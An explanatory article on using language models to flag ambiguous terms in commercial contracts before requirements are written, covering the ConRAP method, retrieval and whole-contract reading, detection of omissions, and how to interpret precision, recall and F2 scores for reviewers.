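# Checking contracts for ambiguity with language models: what the models can flag and what experts must decide

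## What contract ambiguity is and why it is checked before requirements are written

A commercial contract is a legally binding agreement between businesses. For a large project, it is also the earliest detailed description of the work, because its clauses set out what one side must build, run, report and hand over. Contract ambiguity is wording in those clauses that a careful reader cannot settle on one meaning for, such as a vague standard, an obligation with no deadline, or a reference to "the applicable provisions" that doesn't identify them. Lawyers often encounter such wording in a dispute, but requirements analysts, who turn a customer's needs into a list of things to build, encounter it much earlier and must resolve it before anyone can build the right thing.

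Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now make a first pass over a contract for ambiguities. Given a clause, a model lists the terms that look unclear and drafts questions to clarify them. It lists some terms that are clear and misses some that aren't, so people still have to check. Who should check, and what they should look for, depends on how a contract turns into work.

### From clause to requirement

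Lawyers for the two sides negotiate a contract, mostly without the people who will carry it out. Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, put written questions to 15 such people (directors, project managers, engineers and requirements analysts) and then showed the findings to three in-house lawyers. They found that delivery staff take no direct part in negotiations. The lawyers do consult heads of teams before agreeing to terms, but only in unstructured, high-level talks, and two participants added that their teams find clauses arduous to review because of the language. The sample was small, with 18 volunteers, some of whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts, but none of the findings is surprising.

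After a contract is signed, top management and compliance staff usually hold the confidential document, and directors or project managers give particular clauses to particular teams, according to *Generating Clarification Questions for Disambiguating Contracts* (Singhal, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The delivery team, meaning the analysts, engineers and managers who carry out the contract and are not lawyers, then works out what somebody must build or do to meet each clause. This work is called requirements gathering, or requirements elicitation. In *A Transformer-based Approach for Abstractive Summarization of Requirements from Obligations*, Jain, Anish and colleagues (2023) call the first results "seed" requirements, which give analysts a starting point for asking the right questions.

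Suppose a clause obliges a vendor to give "timely support". The requirement eventually written from it might be that a support desk answers urgent calls within 30 minutes, day and night, which is specific enough to draw up a staff rota. But the contract doesn't mention 30 minutes, so either somebody asked the customer or an analyst guessed.

Wrong guesses about unclear wording tend to cost more the longer they go unnoticed. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, point out that an unclear requirement can carry through into later phases of development and lead to costly rework. Ambiguity in a contract can also cause disputes over the bill. Singhal and colleagues (2023) explained that vendors in the service industry normally charge extra for changes the customer requests, but not for fixing bugs in their own work. If the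 clause that defines the service relies on a word like "appropriate", the two sides can disagree about whether a given job was a change or a bug fix, and they may not find out until the invoice arrives.

One such disagreement in the English courts cost the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the public body that handles criminal-record checks, £1.592 million. In 2012 DBS hired Tata Consultancy Services, whose research arm produced the Singhal papers, to run its paper-based processes and build a digital replacement. If the contractor missed a milestone through its own default, DBS "shall promptly issue a Non-conformance Report", and it "will then have the options" in the next clause, which included charging for the delay. DBS never issued a report but claimed the delay payments anyway, arguing that the report was a duty but not a precondition. The trial judge rejected that argument, and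 so did the Court of Appeal in *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025). The judges thought the wording was clear, not ambiguous, but DBS had still misunderstood the clause's effect. Asking what it would lose by not sending the report would have saved DBS the money.

### What counts as ambiguous

Under the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, a contract provision is ambiguous if a reader can reasonably interpret it in more than one way. Garner, who edits the dictionary, calls this the stock formula in *Ambiguity in Law* and says it is less rigorous than it looks, because the doctrine almost never specifies how much support a rival reading needs to count as "reasonable". He also distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has two quite different meanings, while a vague word such as "prompt" or "substantial" has one broad meaning with unclear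 boundaries, and drafters often want the breadth.

Engineers use the word "ambiguous" more broadly. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, start from an engineering standard under which a requirement is unambiguous only when it has a single interpretation. They count vague and incomplete sentences as ambiguous because both fail that test. They drew up the following six types of ambiguity for software engineers who must comply with legislation.

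| Type | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several valid meanings | "Melissa walked to the bank." |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows more than one grouping of the words | "Quickly read and discuss this tutorial." |
| Semantic | Words and grammar are plain, but the sentence still has two meanings in its context | "Fred and Ethel are married." |
| Vagueness | The term has borderline cases or depends on a comparison | "Fred is tall." |
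| Incompleteness | The sentence gives too little detail for the meaning the reader needs | "Combine flour, eggs, and salt to make fresh pasta." |
| Referential | The context does not settle what a word refers to | "The boy told his father about the damage. He was very upset." |

The types overlap, and people apply them unevenly. Massey and colleagues gave 17 graduate students 50 minutes to look for ambiguities in a section of the US rules on electronic health records. The students found an average of 33 each in 104 lines, and nearly all of these fitted one of the six types. But they agreed hardly more than by chance on whether a given paragraph was ambiguous (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The list is therefore useful for knowing what to look for, but it will not resolve disagreements about whether a particular sentence is unclear.

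Three of the types matter most for commercial contracts. For their 2024 paper, Singhal and colleagues labelled sentences from CUAD, a public set of 510 commercial contracts. When they began, they found no lexical, syntactic or semantic ambiguities, and they kept only the other three types. That may be partly because the labellers were four delivery staff, and a panel of lawyers might have found a few. In the student experiment, participants who leaned towards policy and business found about four times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists did.

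*Vagueness.* One contract sentence requires a data processor to keep personal information "sufficiently isolated" from everything else on the server, and to do so in "an appropriate manner". An engineer could read this as requiring a separate table in the same database, a separate database, or a separate machine. These options differ greatly in cost, and the sentence doesn't specify which one is required.

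A clause can be ambiguous because it is incomplete. For example, a contract may require a service provider to tell the customer in writing about every change to the service level agreement, the document that sets how well the service must perform. The wording is clear, but the clause gives no deadline, so the provider could comply by giving notice a month before the change or a month after it.

*Unclear reference.* A service provider must give support "according to the applicable provisions in the Agreement". If the agreement has both a support schedule with response times and a general clause on standards of service, the reader has to work out which applies, or whether both do. Garner's example is an old contract for shipment on the vessel *Peerless*, when two ships had that name.

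A reader can often spot a vague phrase from the sentence alone, but what looks like a missing detail or a loose reference may be explained elsewhere in the document. In one CUAD contract, a clause lets either party pledge the agreement as security for the debts of its "Affiliates". The contract defines that word, though it looks open-ended in the clause itself. An engineer who has received only a few clauses, without the definitions, would struggle to find this out.

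### Clear to a court, useless to an engineer

The DBS contract uses the word "promptly" without giving a number of days. Counsel could cite older authority that a true precondition would normally have a fixed time limit, but the trial judge held that whether someone has acted promptly is a question of fact, and that the word is certain enough to enforce. The Court of Appeal agreed that flexible periods such as "within a reasonable time" can work in a clause of this kind. A judge applies the word afterwards, with the whole history of the project in evidence, but the manager who has to set a reminder in the workflow needs a number of days beforehand.

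In the UK Supreme Court case *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the contractor had designed and installed foundations for two offshore wind farms. The technical requirements named an international design standard, J101, and specified a "design life" of 20 years. Engineers can work from those terms, because J101 sets a target for the yearly probability of failure, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and its default design life is 20 years. But another sentence in the same document required that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The foundations started to fail in 2010, little more than a year after completion.

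The courts disagreed about what the contractor had promised. The trial judge held it liable on the strength of that sentence, but the appeal judges reversed the decision and thought the sentence "too slender a thread" to carry a 20-year guarantee. The Supreme Court then held the contractor liable after all. Lord Neuberger did not decide whether the contractor had promised that the foundations would last 20 years or that their design would be good for 20 years, because it had broken the promise on either reading. The failure came from a value in J101 that was wrong by a factor of about ten and made the connections look far stronger than they were, but who paid the €26.25 million for remedial work depended on the contract's wording. Garner would treat that much disagreement among careful judges as evidence, though not proof, that a text supports more than one serious reading.

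Ambiguity is harder for reviewers to catch when everybody finds the term clear, because nobody has a reason to ask what it means. Nair and Anish give the example of a requirement that a system provide "real-time analytics on server performance". A system administrator may think this means figures that refresh every minute, a software engineer may think it means millisecond precision, and a business manager might be satisfied with hourly or even daily updates.

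Many unclear terms do no harm. Singhal and colleagues cite a clause requiring a vendor's staff to behave in a "businesslike manner" at the buyer's sites, which is vague, but no deliverable depends on it. The students in the 2014 experiment judged 216 paragraphs fit for engineers to build from, even though they had marked unintended ambiguities in 104 of them.

### Two kinds of expert

These cases require both legal and technical knowledge, which one person seldom has. The lawyer knows a term's legal effect, such as whether a court would enforce "promptly", whether a report is a precondition of payment, or which of two conflicting clauses prevails. The delivery team know what details they need before they can build, usually something like a number, a named standard, a file format or a person to send the notice to. A lawyer can find nothing wrong with the notification clause above, and an analyst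 can see a familiar engineering figure in the "lifetime of 20 years" clause and miss a liability of more than €26 million.

Some evidence suggests that the two groups notice different things. The technologists among the 2014 students found 1.8 times as many incomplete statements as the policy analysts did, but with nine people in one group and eight in the other, the ratio is only a rough indication. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues ran a follow-up with 48 participants, reported in *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (2015). They found that people could consistently pick out the words they thought ambiguous but could not agree on a rationale. They concluded that software engineers can probably locate the unclear parts of a legal text but then need other expertise to resolve them.

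The views of the three lawyers in the 2023 survey fit this division. Nine of the 15 delivery staff had named ambiguous language as a source of unfairness. The lawyers disagreed, because contracts often leave wording open on purpose, and they advised against adding detail to the contract to remove ambiguity. But they recommended that the two groups clear up any doubtful term before implementation starts. Checking the contract before anyone writes requirements is useful because the clarified meaning can go into the requirements even if it never goes into the contract.

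In this literature, "expert review" can refer to different kinds of experts. The 2024 paper that introduced the flagging method ConRAP is written for delivery teams. Its ethics statement warns that the method is no substitute for the "expertise and scrutiny" of non-legal staff, so the experts in question are analysts and engineers. A year earlier, much the same research group gave a nearly identical warning about the expertise of legal professionals. A firm that reads "experts reviewed the output" should find out which experts, because analysts may have approved every flag without anyone asking what the terms do in law.

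### Flags, false alarms and misses

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. To check a contract sentence for ambiguity, someone gives the model the sentence and an instruction. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues instructed the model to list the sentence's vague phrases, its missing details, and questions to clarify each. For the notification clause, the output might note that the deadline is missing and include the question "Within how many days must the provider notify the customer?" The model has only the text it receives and general patterns of language to work from, so its output can't reflect what the parties discussed or what the team needs unless someone includes that too.

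A *flag* is the tool's claim that a particular term is vague, incomplete, missing or refers to something unclear. A *clarification question* is the question that would settle it. A *false alarm* is a flag on a term that is clear enough for its purpose, and a *miss* is an ambiguity that the tool did not flag. The 2023 study has examples of both errors involving the word "frequently". One clause required a system to prompt users for a new password "frequently, but in any case, at least once in 2 weeks". A classifier marked it as a problem, which was a false alarm because the second half of the phrase sets a firm minimum. The misses came from another model, which passed many sentences with "frequently" or "adequate" as fair when they were not. Both models are now old and small, so the examples show what the errors look like but not how common they are today.

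Two ratios describe a tool's accuracy. Suppose a contract has 100 sentences, the people who will do the work judge 20 of them ambiguous, and a tool flags 30. Of those flags, 18 are right and 12 are false alarms, and the tool misses 2 ambiguous sentences.

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 18 out of 30, or 60%.
- *Recall* is the share of real ambiguities that the tool flagged: 18 out of 20, or 90%.

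Improving recall often lowers precision, and vice versa. A tool that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, and it would save nobody any reading. Singhal and colleagues still give recall more weight when they score ConRAP, because a missed ambiguity can lead to penalties. A false alarm mostly takes up a reviewer's time, though it may also try the customer's patience if the question is sent to them.

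Both ratios also depend on who decided that 20 sentences were ambiguous. A lawyer might call a flag on "promptly" a false alarm, while the manager who has to set up the workflow would call it correct. Even the two Singhal papers used different rules. The 2023 labellers counted a vague term as fair if it had no direct effect on implementation, so they accepted "businesslike manner". The 2024 labellers were told to ignore how serious an ambiguity was, so a flag on the same phrase would presumably have counted as correct.

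## Producing the flags and the clarification questions

Flagging the unclear terms in a contract requires judging what each sentence leaves open and whether another part of the contract settles it. ConRAP, the method that Singhal and colleagues published in 2024, handles these judgements in separate steps. A team building a tool today would probably not copy ConRAP exactly, but it is the easiest place to start because most later methods change one of its steps.

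### One sentence through ConRAP

A long outsourcing contract might include a clause that requires the service provider to "notify the Customer in writing of any changes to the Service Level Agreement".

1. The language model receives this one sentence, with an instruction to list its vague phrases and its missing details. It might list "any changes" as vague, because correcting a typing error is a change too. It might also list three missing details: the deadline, the person who should get the notice, and whether an email counts as writing.
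2. In the same reply, the model writes a clarification question for each item. If it has listed nothing, ConRAP marks the sentence as unambiguous and stops there.
3. Separately, a program cuts the whole contract into chunks of 400 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a chunk is roughly 300 words. Neighbouring chunks share 20 tokens, so that a cut is less likely to lose something important.
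4. An embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, does this for every chunk and every question. Passages about similar things get similar numbers, so the program can fetch the chunks closest to each question.
5. The language model receives the question with those chunks and tries to answer it. The instruction tells it not to make anything up, and to reply "Answer Not Specified" if it doesn't know. Suppose the contract has a general clause under which all notices go by email to the customer's contract manager. That answers two of the four questions.
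6. ConRAP takes the answered questions off the list and shows them to the user separately, with their answers. If any question remains, it flags the sentence. Here the deadline and the meaning of "any changes" are still open, so the reviewer gets a flag with two questions to put to the customer.

The instruction in step 1 is to produce a list. Singhal and colleagues found that asking whether a sentence is ambiguous, with or without a request to reason step by step, missed more ambiguous sentences than asking for a list.

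The researchers sorted the details in their contracts into ten kinds to help them decide what might be missing from a sentence. The right-hand column below shows how these kinds apply to the notification clause.

| Kind of detail | Question it answers | In the notification clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | The service provider |
| Action | What must they do? | Notify the customer |
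| Object or definition | What do they act on? | Changes to the service level agreement |
| Condition | In what circumstances? | Whenever there is a change |
| Modality | How firm is the duty? | "Shall", so it is compulsory |
| Quantity | How much, or to what extent? | "Any" change, however small |
| Time | When, how often, for how long? | Missing |
| Place | Where, or in which jurisdiction? | No address for the notice |
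| Quality | How? | "In writing", which may or may not include email |
| Reference | According to what? | No mention of a notice procedure |

The final prompt leaves out the list because adding it made the prompt longer and more expensive to run without improving the results. The model therefore has to identify what a sentence lacks without it. ConRAP also gives every kind of detail the same weight. It flags a missing postal address just as it flags a missing deadline, and someone else has to decide which one matters.

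### Why the sentence comes first and the contract second

The model was first shown one sentence without the rest of the contract, which a human reader would have to hand. This was partly because most models of the time could take in only part of a contract at once. The order also suits the types of ambiguity, since a single sentence is enough to spot a vague phrase but not to confirm a missing detail or a loose reference.

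Singhal and colleagues also tested two versions of the more obvious design. One put similar clauses from the contract into the prompt next to the sentence, and the other added definitions of the names and terms in the sentence. ConRAP found 97% of the ambiguous sentences, compared with 49% with similar clauses and 66% with definitions, and a larger share of its flags were correct.

The paper doesn't explain the gap, but there is a plausible reason for the poor result with similar clauses. The clauses most similar to a sentence about notifying the customer are other sentences about notifying the customer, while the clause that answers "Who should receive the notice?" may look quite different. The program can search for that clause only once it has the question. Seeing a page of related clauses may also lead a model to treat the matter as covered before it has identified what is unclear. The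 test used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the gap may be a different size with current models. ConRAP's extra steps made it take about 2.4 times as long as a single direct prompt.

### How a wrong answer erases a real ambiguity

The answering step can only remove questions. If it misses an answer that is in the contract, the customer only gets a needless question. If it produces an answer that the contract doesn't give, it removes the question and perhaps the flag too.

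Suppose the outsourcing contract also requires 30 days' notice of any change to the provider's prices. That clause mentions notice, changes and days, so its numbers will be close to those of the question about the deadline. If the model overlooks the word "prices", it will answer "30 days" and ConRAP will drop the question. An analyst may then build a 30-day reminder into the workflow, although the parties never agreed to that deadline.

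The ConRAP paper reports a similar error. An insurance clause required cover with limits "not less than $5,000,000 per occurrence and aggregate". The model answered $5,000,000 to a question about the maximum aggregate limit, but that figure is the minimum.

Delivery staff checked 457 of ConRAP's answers and accepted 383, or 84%. The other 74 include answers the model failed to find as well as wrong or invented ones, so the figure doesn't show how many real ambiguities ConRAP dropped. Counting flagged sentences wouldn't show this either, because the 457 questions came from only 100 sentences, or four or five each, and one open question keeps a sentence flagged. ConRAP could drop the question about the deadline, keep a trivial one about email, and still get credit for flagging the sentence.

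Definitions cause a subtler version of the problem, because a defined word can look ordinary. In one CUAD distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked GPT-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model, whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The model answered incorrectly when it had only the clause, but correctly once it had the definition. However, retrieval often fails to supply the definition. When the researchers retrieved eight passages for each question about a CUAD contract, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

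Asking the model the same question again is a poor way to catch errors. In a test with invented company jargon, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first answered 229 questions wrong. When asked each of these ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them. For familiar words with a special local meaning, its stated confidence didn't help identify the wrong answers.

Supplying the definitions helps somewhat. On 1,500 contract questions, doing so corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 82% to 88% when Wu and Xiao supplemented the retrieved passages with definitions of the terms their program recognised. Models wrote most of the questions and the answer key, and one of the researchers found 14 defective questions in a sample of 27 that deliberately included many doubtful ones, so the exact percentages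 may be unreliable. Even so, a tool that retrieves passages should always include the definitions of the capitalised terms in them.

Two other precautions take little effort. The prompt can require the model to quote the words that answer each question, which would make the mix-up over prices easy to spot. The reviewer can read the answered questions as well as the open ones. ConRAP already returns them, and they are the only part of its output where the reviewer could notice an erased ambiguity.

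Splitting the contract more carefully also helps a little. A 400-token chunk ends wherever the count runs out, which may be halfway through a list of exceptions. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) points out that larger chunks keep more of the context and have room for longer answers, although it still cuts its documents into uniform pieces. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) describes splitting credit card agreements at the section headings first, then dividing long sections into pieces of about 900 tokens that overlap by 160. *StrucChunk* (2026) builds the document's structure and cross-references into each chunk. On 1,211 legal queries that depended on a cross-reference, this put the right section among the top five results 2.3% more often than a method that used the document's hierarchy alone.

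### Giving the model the whole contract

Giving the model the whole contract avoids most of these retrieval problems. Current models can take in far more text than the models of 2023, and a credit card agreement is only 13,000 to 20,000 tokens long. In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, six transactional documents at once, about 163,000 tokens in all. A second model judged whether its answers from the full documents or its answers from ten retrieved passages were closer to a verified reference.

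Retrieval and whole-text reading tied on 16 of the 18 questions that the documents could answer. The judging model preferred whole-text reading on the other two, which both drew on several clauses that refer to one another. This would be expected if the retriever had missed a clause, but the researchers hadn't confirmed the cause. Retrieval used about one-seventeenth as many tokens as whole-text reading. A third approach, in which the model chose passages from an index of summaries, definitions and cross-references, tied with whole-text reading on all 18 questions.

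Eighteen questions are too few to settle much, and the researchers work for Syntheia, a company that sells an index of this kind. A tie could also mean that both answers were wrong. But the result suggests that reading the whole text is worth its cost for a single contract, where the extra tokens are affordable and missing "Affiliates" in the definitions is worse than a slightly larger bill. In a large deal, the amendments, side letters and schedules may not fit into one prompt, and models tend to lose track of details in the middle of very long texts.

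Giving a model the whole contract also makes it more likely to fill a gap with a guess instead of flagging it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked language models to predict it from the rest of the document. The models recovered the term nearly nine times in ten. Arbel and Hoffman think this could help courts, which could treat a model's prediction as evidence of what the parties meant. For a delivery team it is a hazard. If a contract is full of 30-day periods and one period is missing, "30 days" is a good guess, and it will look like a term stated in the contract. Even if the guess is right, the customer hasn't agreed to it, and the analyst won't know there was anything to ask.

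A sensible combination would keep ConRAP's first step, in which the model sees only the sentence and writes questions about it, but give the model the whole contract instead of chunks when it answers them. The model would have to quote the clause that states each answer. If it could only infer an answer, the question would stay open on the list, with the inferred answer as a suggestion. This proposal is an inference from the results above. Neither Hany and colleagues nor Arbel and Hoffman measured how well a model flags ambiguity.

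### Comparing how novices and experts would read a term

ConRAP depends on the model detecting that a term is open to interpretation, which is difficult with phrases like "real-time analytics". Nair and Anish tried to catch such terms by simulating readers who know different amounts about the subject.

The early steps are much the same as ConRAP's. A model picks out terms that people might read in more than one way, writes a question about each, and checks whether the answer is elsewhere in the document. If it isn't, the method uses three collections of Wikipedia articles. For a specification of a road-weather system, the "novice" collection held the 99 articles that matched the document's keywords. The "intermediate" collection added articles from the same categories, for a total of 5,385, and the "expert" collection added articles from subcategories, for a total of 31,774.

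The program fetches the three passages closest to the question from each reader's collection and treats them as that reader's understanding of the term. It then forms all 27 possible groups of one novice, one intermediate and one expert passage. If the passages in at least one group are all similar enough to each other, the program counts the three readers as agreeing. Otherwise it flags the requirement.

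Nair and Anish tested this on two transport specifications with 288 requirements, 76 of which experts had marked as ambiguous in this sense. They used 60% of the requirements to set the similarity threshold and tested on the rest. The best of four models, GPT-4o-mini, reached an average recall of 0.75 across clear and ambiguous requirements. But the test portion contained only about 30 ambiguous requirements, and neither document was a contract.

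The idea is attractive because people who misread contracts do differ in what they know, but the simulation is a weak stand-in for them. Nair and Anish say they are modelling only relative differences in knowledge, not real expertise, and a reader with more Wikipedia articles isn't much like an engineer with 20 years in the job. The larger collections also appear to contain the smaller ones. If so, the same passage can turn up for all three readers, and the program will count that as agreement. The method also failed to flag a requirement to detect "data submission errors" because the three sets of passages were vague in similar ways.

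The collections can mislead in the other direction. Nair and Anish also had the models rewrite each ambiguous requirement using the expert collection. One requirement was for a traffic-data system to calculate "measures of effectiveness", which a model rewrote as measures of daylight, with thresholds in lux. An analyst would catch that error immediately, but a wrong answer from a neighbouring field of transport would be harder to spot. Nair and Anish require an analyst to approve every rewrite.

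For contracts, a more promising version might replace Wikipedia with documents from the contract's readers, such as the customer's operating manuals and the vendor's service descriptions. If the customer's manual defines "business hours" as 8 to 8 and the vendor's service description defines them as 9 to 5, the team can ask which hours the contract means. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Terms that are missing altogether

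None of the methods so far detects a missing clause. The verb "notify" raises the question "when?", which can reveal a missing deadline. But ConRAP starts from the contract's sentences, so it has nothing to work from when a whole clause is missing. Such gaps can be expensive. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over a casino project, the contract had no waiver of consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits). *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting liability at $14.5 million.

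Language models generally have trouble noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at spotting added text but far worse at spotting removed text. The suggested reason is that models produce an answer by giving weight to relevant pieces of the text, a mechanism called attention, and a gap contains nothing to give weight to. This would make a missing contract term harder to flag than a vague phrase, which the model can quote.

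The most detailed evidence on what to do about this comes from medicine. Some doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such a check can find omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete version and a flawed one. They made the flawed version by removing a fact in 298 pairs and by adding or altering one in the other 202.

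They then tried eight designs for the checking model. The designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement didn't produce a usable check.

Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of smaller questions did help. In one version, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether each fact is in the note. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that follows the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The best of the ordinary scoring designs had caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%.

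So the list of checks restored a good part of the lost detection, but most omissions still went undetected. On real notes from commercial products, the same two methods caught more of the omissions but also flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which a review panel had found no problem. A user would therefore have to reset the thresholds.

Fox and colleagues found that giving the checking model the list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement. The rest came from making it give a separate verdict on each fact. That may be why the ten kinds of detail didn't help ConRAP. The ConRAP researchers pasted the list into a prompt that still asked, in effect, what was missing, and didn't have the model go through the kinds one by one. Trying again with ten separate questions per sentence and a current model would take few resources.

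The medical result carries over to contracts only partly, because a consultation has a transcript that supplies the list of what should be included, while there is usually no comparable record of what the parties to a contract meant to include. Somebody has to write that list, most naturally as a checklist of required terms for each type of clause. The entries could come from the company's standard contract, the law that governs the deal, and the details the delivery team has had to follow up on in earlier projects.

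*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) is a useful source of ideas for checks because it records what tends to be missing from legal clauses that language models write. It doesn't survey contracts drafted by lawyers, but anyone who has managed a contract will recognize the gaps. The questions in the right-hand column show how to turn some of these gaps into checks.

| Clause | What tends to be missing | A check with a yes-or-no answer |
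|---|---|---|
| Termination | Time to put a breach right; duties after the end date | Does the contract state how long a party has to fix a breach before the other can terminate? |
| Insurance | Minimum cover; proof of insurance | Does it state a minimum sum insured? |
| Subcontracting | Approval; audit rights; continuing liability | Does it state whether the customer must approve a subcontractor? |
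| Confidentiality | How long the duty lasts; what to do after a leak | Does it state whether the duty continues after the contract ends? |

For each item on the checklist, the model should either quote the contract language that satisfies it or report that it found none. A lawyer and someone from the delivery team should both contribute items, since a lawyer may not think to ask for a file format and an engineer is unlikely to notice that a waiver of consequential damages is missing. The checklist will still only help find gaps that somebody anticipated.

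A model's report that a term is absent also needs checking. In *ContractEval* (2025), models wrongly reported that a contract had no relevant clause at rates ranging from about 1% to over 30%. It is worth searching the contract by hand for a few minutes before asking the customer about an apparently missing term, because it may be in a schedule.

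## Working out what an accuracy score means for the reviewer

ConRAP's headline result is an F2 score of 0.87 out of 1. The F2 score combines precision and recall into one number and gives recall more weight. It is different from the share of sentences classified correctly, which was about 70% for ConRAP. Some of the sentences ConRAP didn't flag were ambiguous, so a contract manager who reviewed only the flagged sentences would miss them.

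Singhal and colleagues' result dates from 2024 and comes from GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show what a tool built today can do. It is still a good worked example because they published enough figures to work out what a reviewer would have had to deal with. A reviewer can apply the same arithmetic to any vendor's score.

### From ratios to sentences

The test set had 1,000 sentences, of which delivery staff had labelled 524 ambiguous. ConRAP's recall was 0.97, so it caught about 508 of the 524 and missed 16. Its precision was 0.64, so those 508 were 64% of its flags. It therefore raised about 794 flags, of which 286 were false alarms. It correctly passed the remaining 190 clear sentences. These counts, and those below that build on them, are calculated from the rounded published figures, so each could be off by a few sentences.

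| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 508 | 16 | 524 |
| Clear | 286 | 190 | 476 |
| Total | 794 | 206 | 1,000 |

ConRAP therefore flagged 60% of the clear sentences. About 8% of the sentences it did not flag were ambiguous. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would still have to read 79% of all the sentences. Even a perfect tool would have left 52% to read, because that many sentences were ambiguous.

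The counts also show that nearly all of ConRAP's ability to tell clear sentences from ambiguous ones came from its second stage. The first stage, which works from the sentence alone, had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.98, which means it flagged about 951 of the 1,000 sentences. The second stage, which looks for answers in the rest of the contract, then removed about 150 false alarms, along with five or six real ambiguities.

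### What the F2 score rewards

F2 belongs to a family of scores called F-beta:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The family of Fβ scores goes back to a 1979 book by van Rijsbergen on information retrieval. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) explains that β is meant to let the user treat recall as β times as important as precision. The exact meaning is that when recall is β times as high as precision, a small gain in either one raises the score by the same amount.

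The formula is easier to interpret when it is written in counts, as Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, does:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × caught ÷ ((1 + β²) × caught + β² × missed + false alarms)

In this form, each miss weighs β² times as much as a false alarm, so F2 counts one miss as heavily as four false alarms. ConRAP's counts give an F2 of 2,540 ÷ 2,890, or 0.88. Rounding could explain the difference from the published 0.87.

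Whether 0.87 is good depends on how it compares with the score of a tool that flags every sentence. Such a tool has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of sentences that are ambiguous, 0.524. Its F2 score is 5 × 0.524 ÷ (4 × 0.524 + 1), or about 0.85. ConRAP's first stage alone scored 0.84, which is the same for practical purposes. Ferrer would call a system ineffective if it scored below this baseline.

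Most of the published results are poor by that standard. Singhal and colleagues tried four language models with five prompting methods each, and only the full ConRAP with GPT-3.5 beat the baseline. GPT-3.5 scored 0.67 when asked directly whether a sentence was ambiguous and 0.75 when asked to reason step by step. The scores are still useful for comparing methods, since ConRAP did much better than the direct prompt. But the F2 scores make the direct prompt look more useful than it was, and they don't show how little the first stage was filtering.

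Ferrer also objects that F-beta gives higher scores to systems that flag more sentences, even when the extra flags don't reduce the overall harm from errors. She compares three imaginary systems that each make 250 errors on 1,000 items, half of them positive. The F1 score, which is supposed to weigh misses and false alarms equally, is 0.80 if all the errors are false alarms, 0.75 if they are evenly split, and 0.67 if they are all misses.

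Her preferred measure is expected cost. The user decides what each kind of error costs, adds up the costs, and divides the total by the cost of the best policy that ignores the text, such as flagging everything. A result of 1 means that the tool is no better than that policy. If a miss costs as much as four false alarms, ConRAP's 16 misses and 286 false alarms cost 4 × 16 + 286 = 350, against 476 for flagging everything, which gives 0.74. The full tool therefore cuts the cost of errors by about a quarter, while the first stage alone scores about 1 and leaves the cost roughly unchanged. This difference is much easier to explain to a manager than 0.87 against 0.85.

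### How expensive a miss can be before the filter stops paying

Checking four false alarms is worthwhile if it prevents one missed contract term. The "Not flagged" column of the table can be used to work out when ConRAP stops being useful as a filter. Compared with reading everything, a reviewer who skips the unflagged sentences avoids 190 clear ones and misses 16 ambiguous ones, or about 12 clear sentences avoided for each ambiguity missed (190 ÷ 16). So the filter is useful only if a miss does less harm than about 12 false alarms. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 15.

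Suppose an analyst takes three minutes to read and dismiss a clear sentence, or 36 minutes for twelve. If one missed ambiguity in 100 leads to ten working days of rework and the other 99 lead to none, the average miss adds 48 minutes of work. That is more than 36 minutes, so the analyst should read the whole contract. Ten days of rework is modest for a large project, and the estimate leaves out disputes like the DBS case.

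The labels didn't record how serious each ambiguity was, so some of the 16 misses may have been as harmless as "businesslike manner", as some of the ambiguities that ConRAP caught surely were. A team that cares only about terms that affect a deliverable would need to know how many of the misses involved such terms, and the published figures don't show this.

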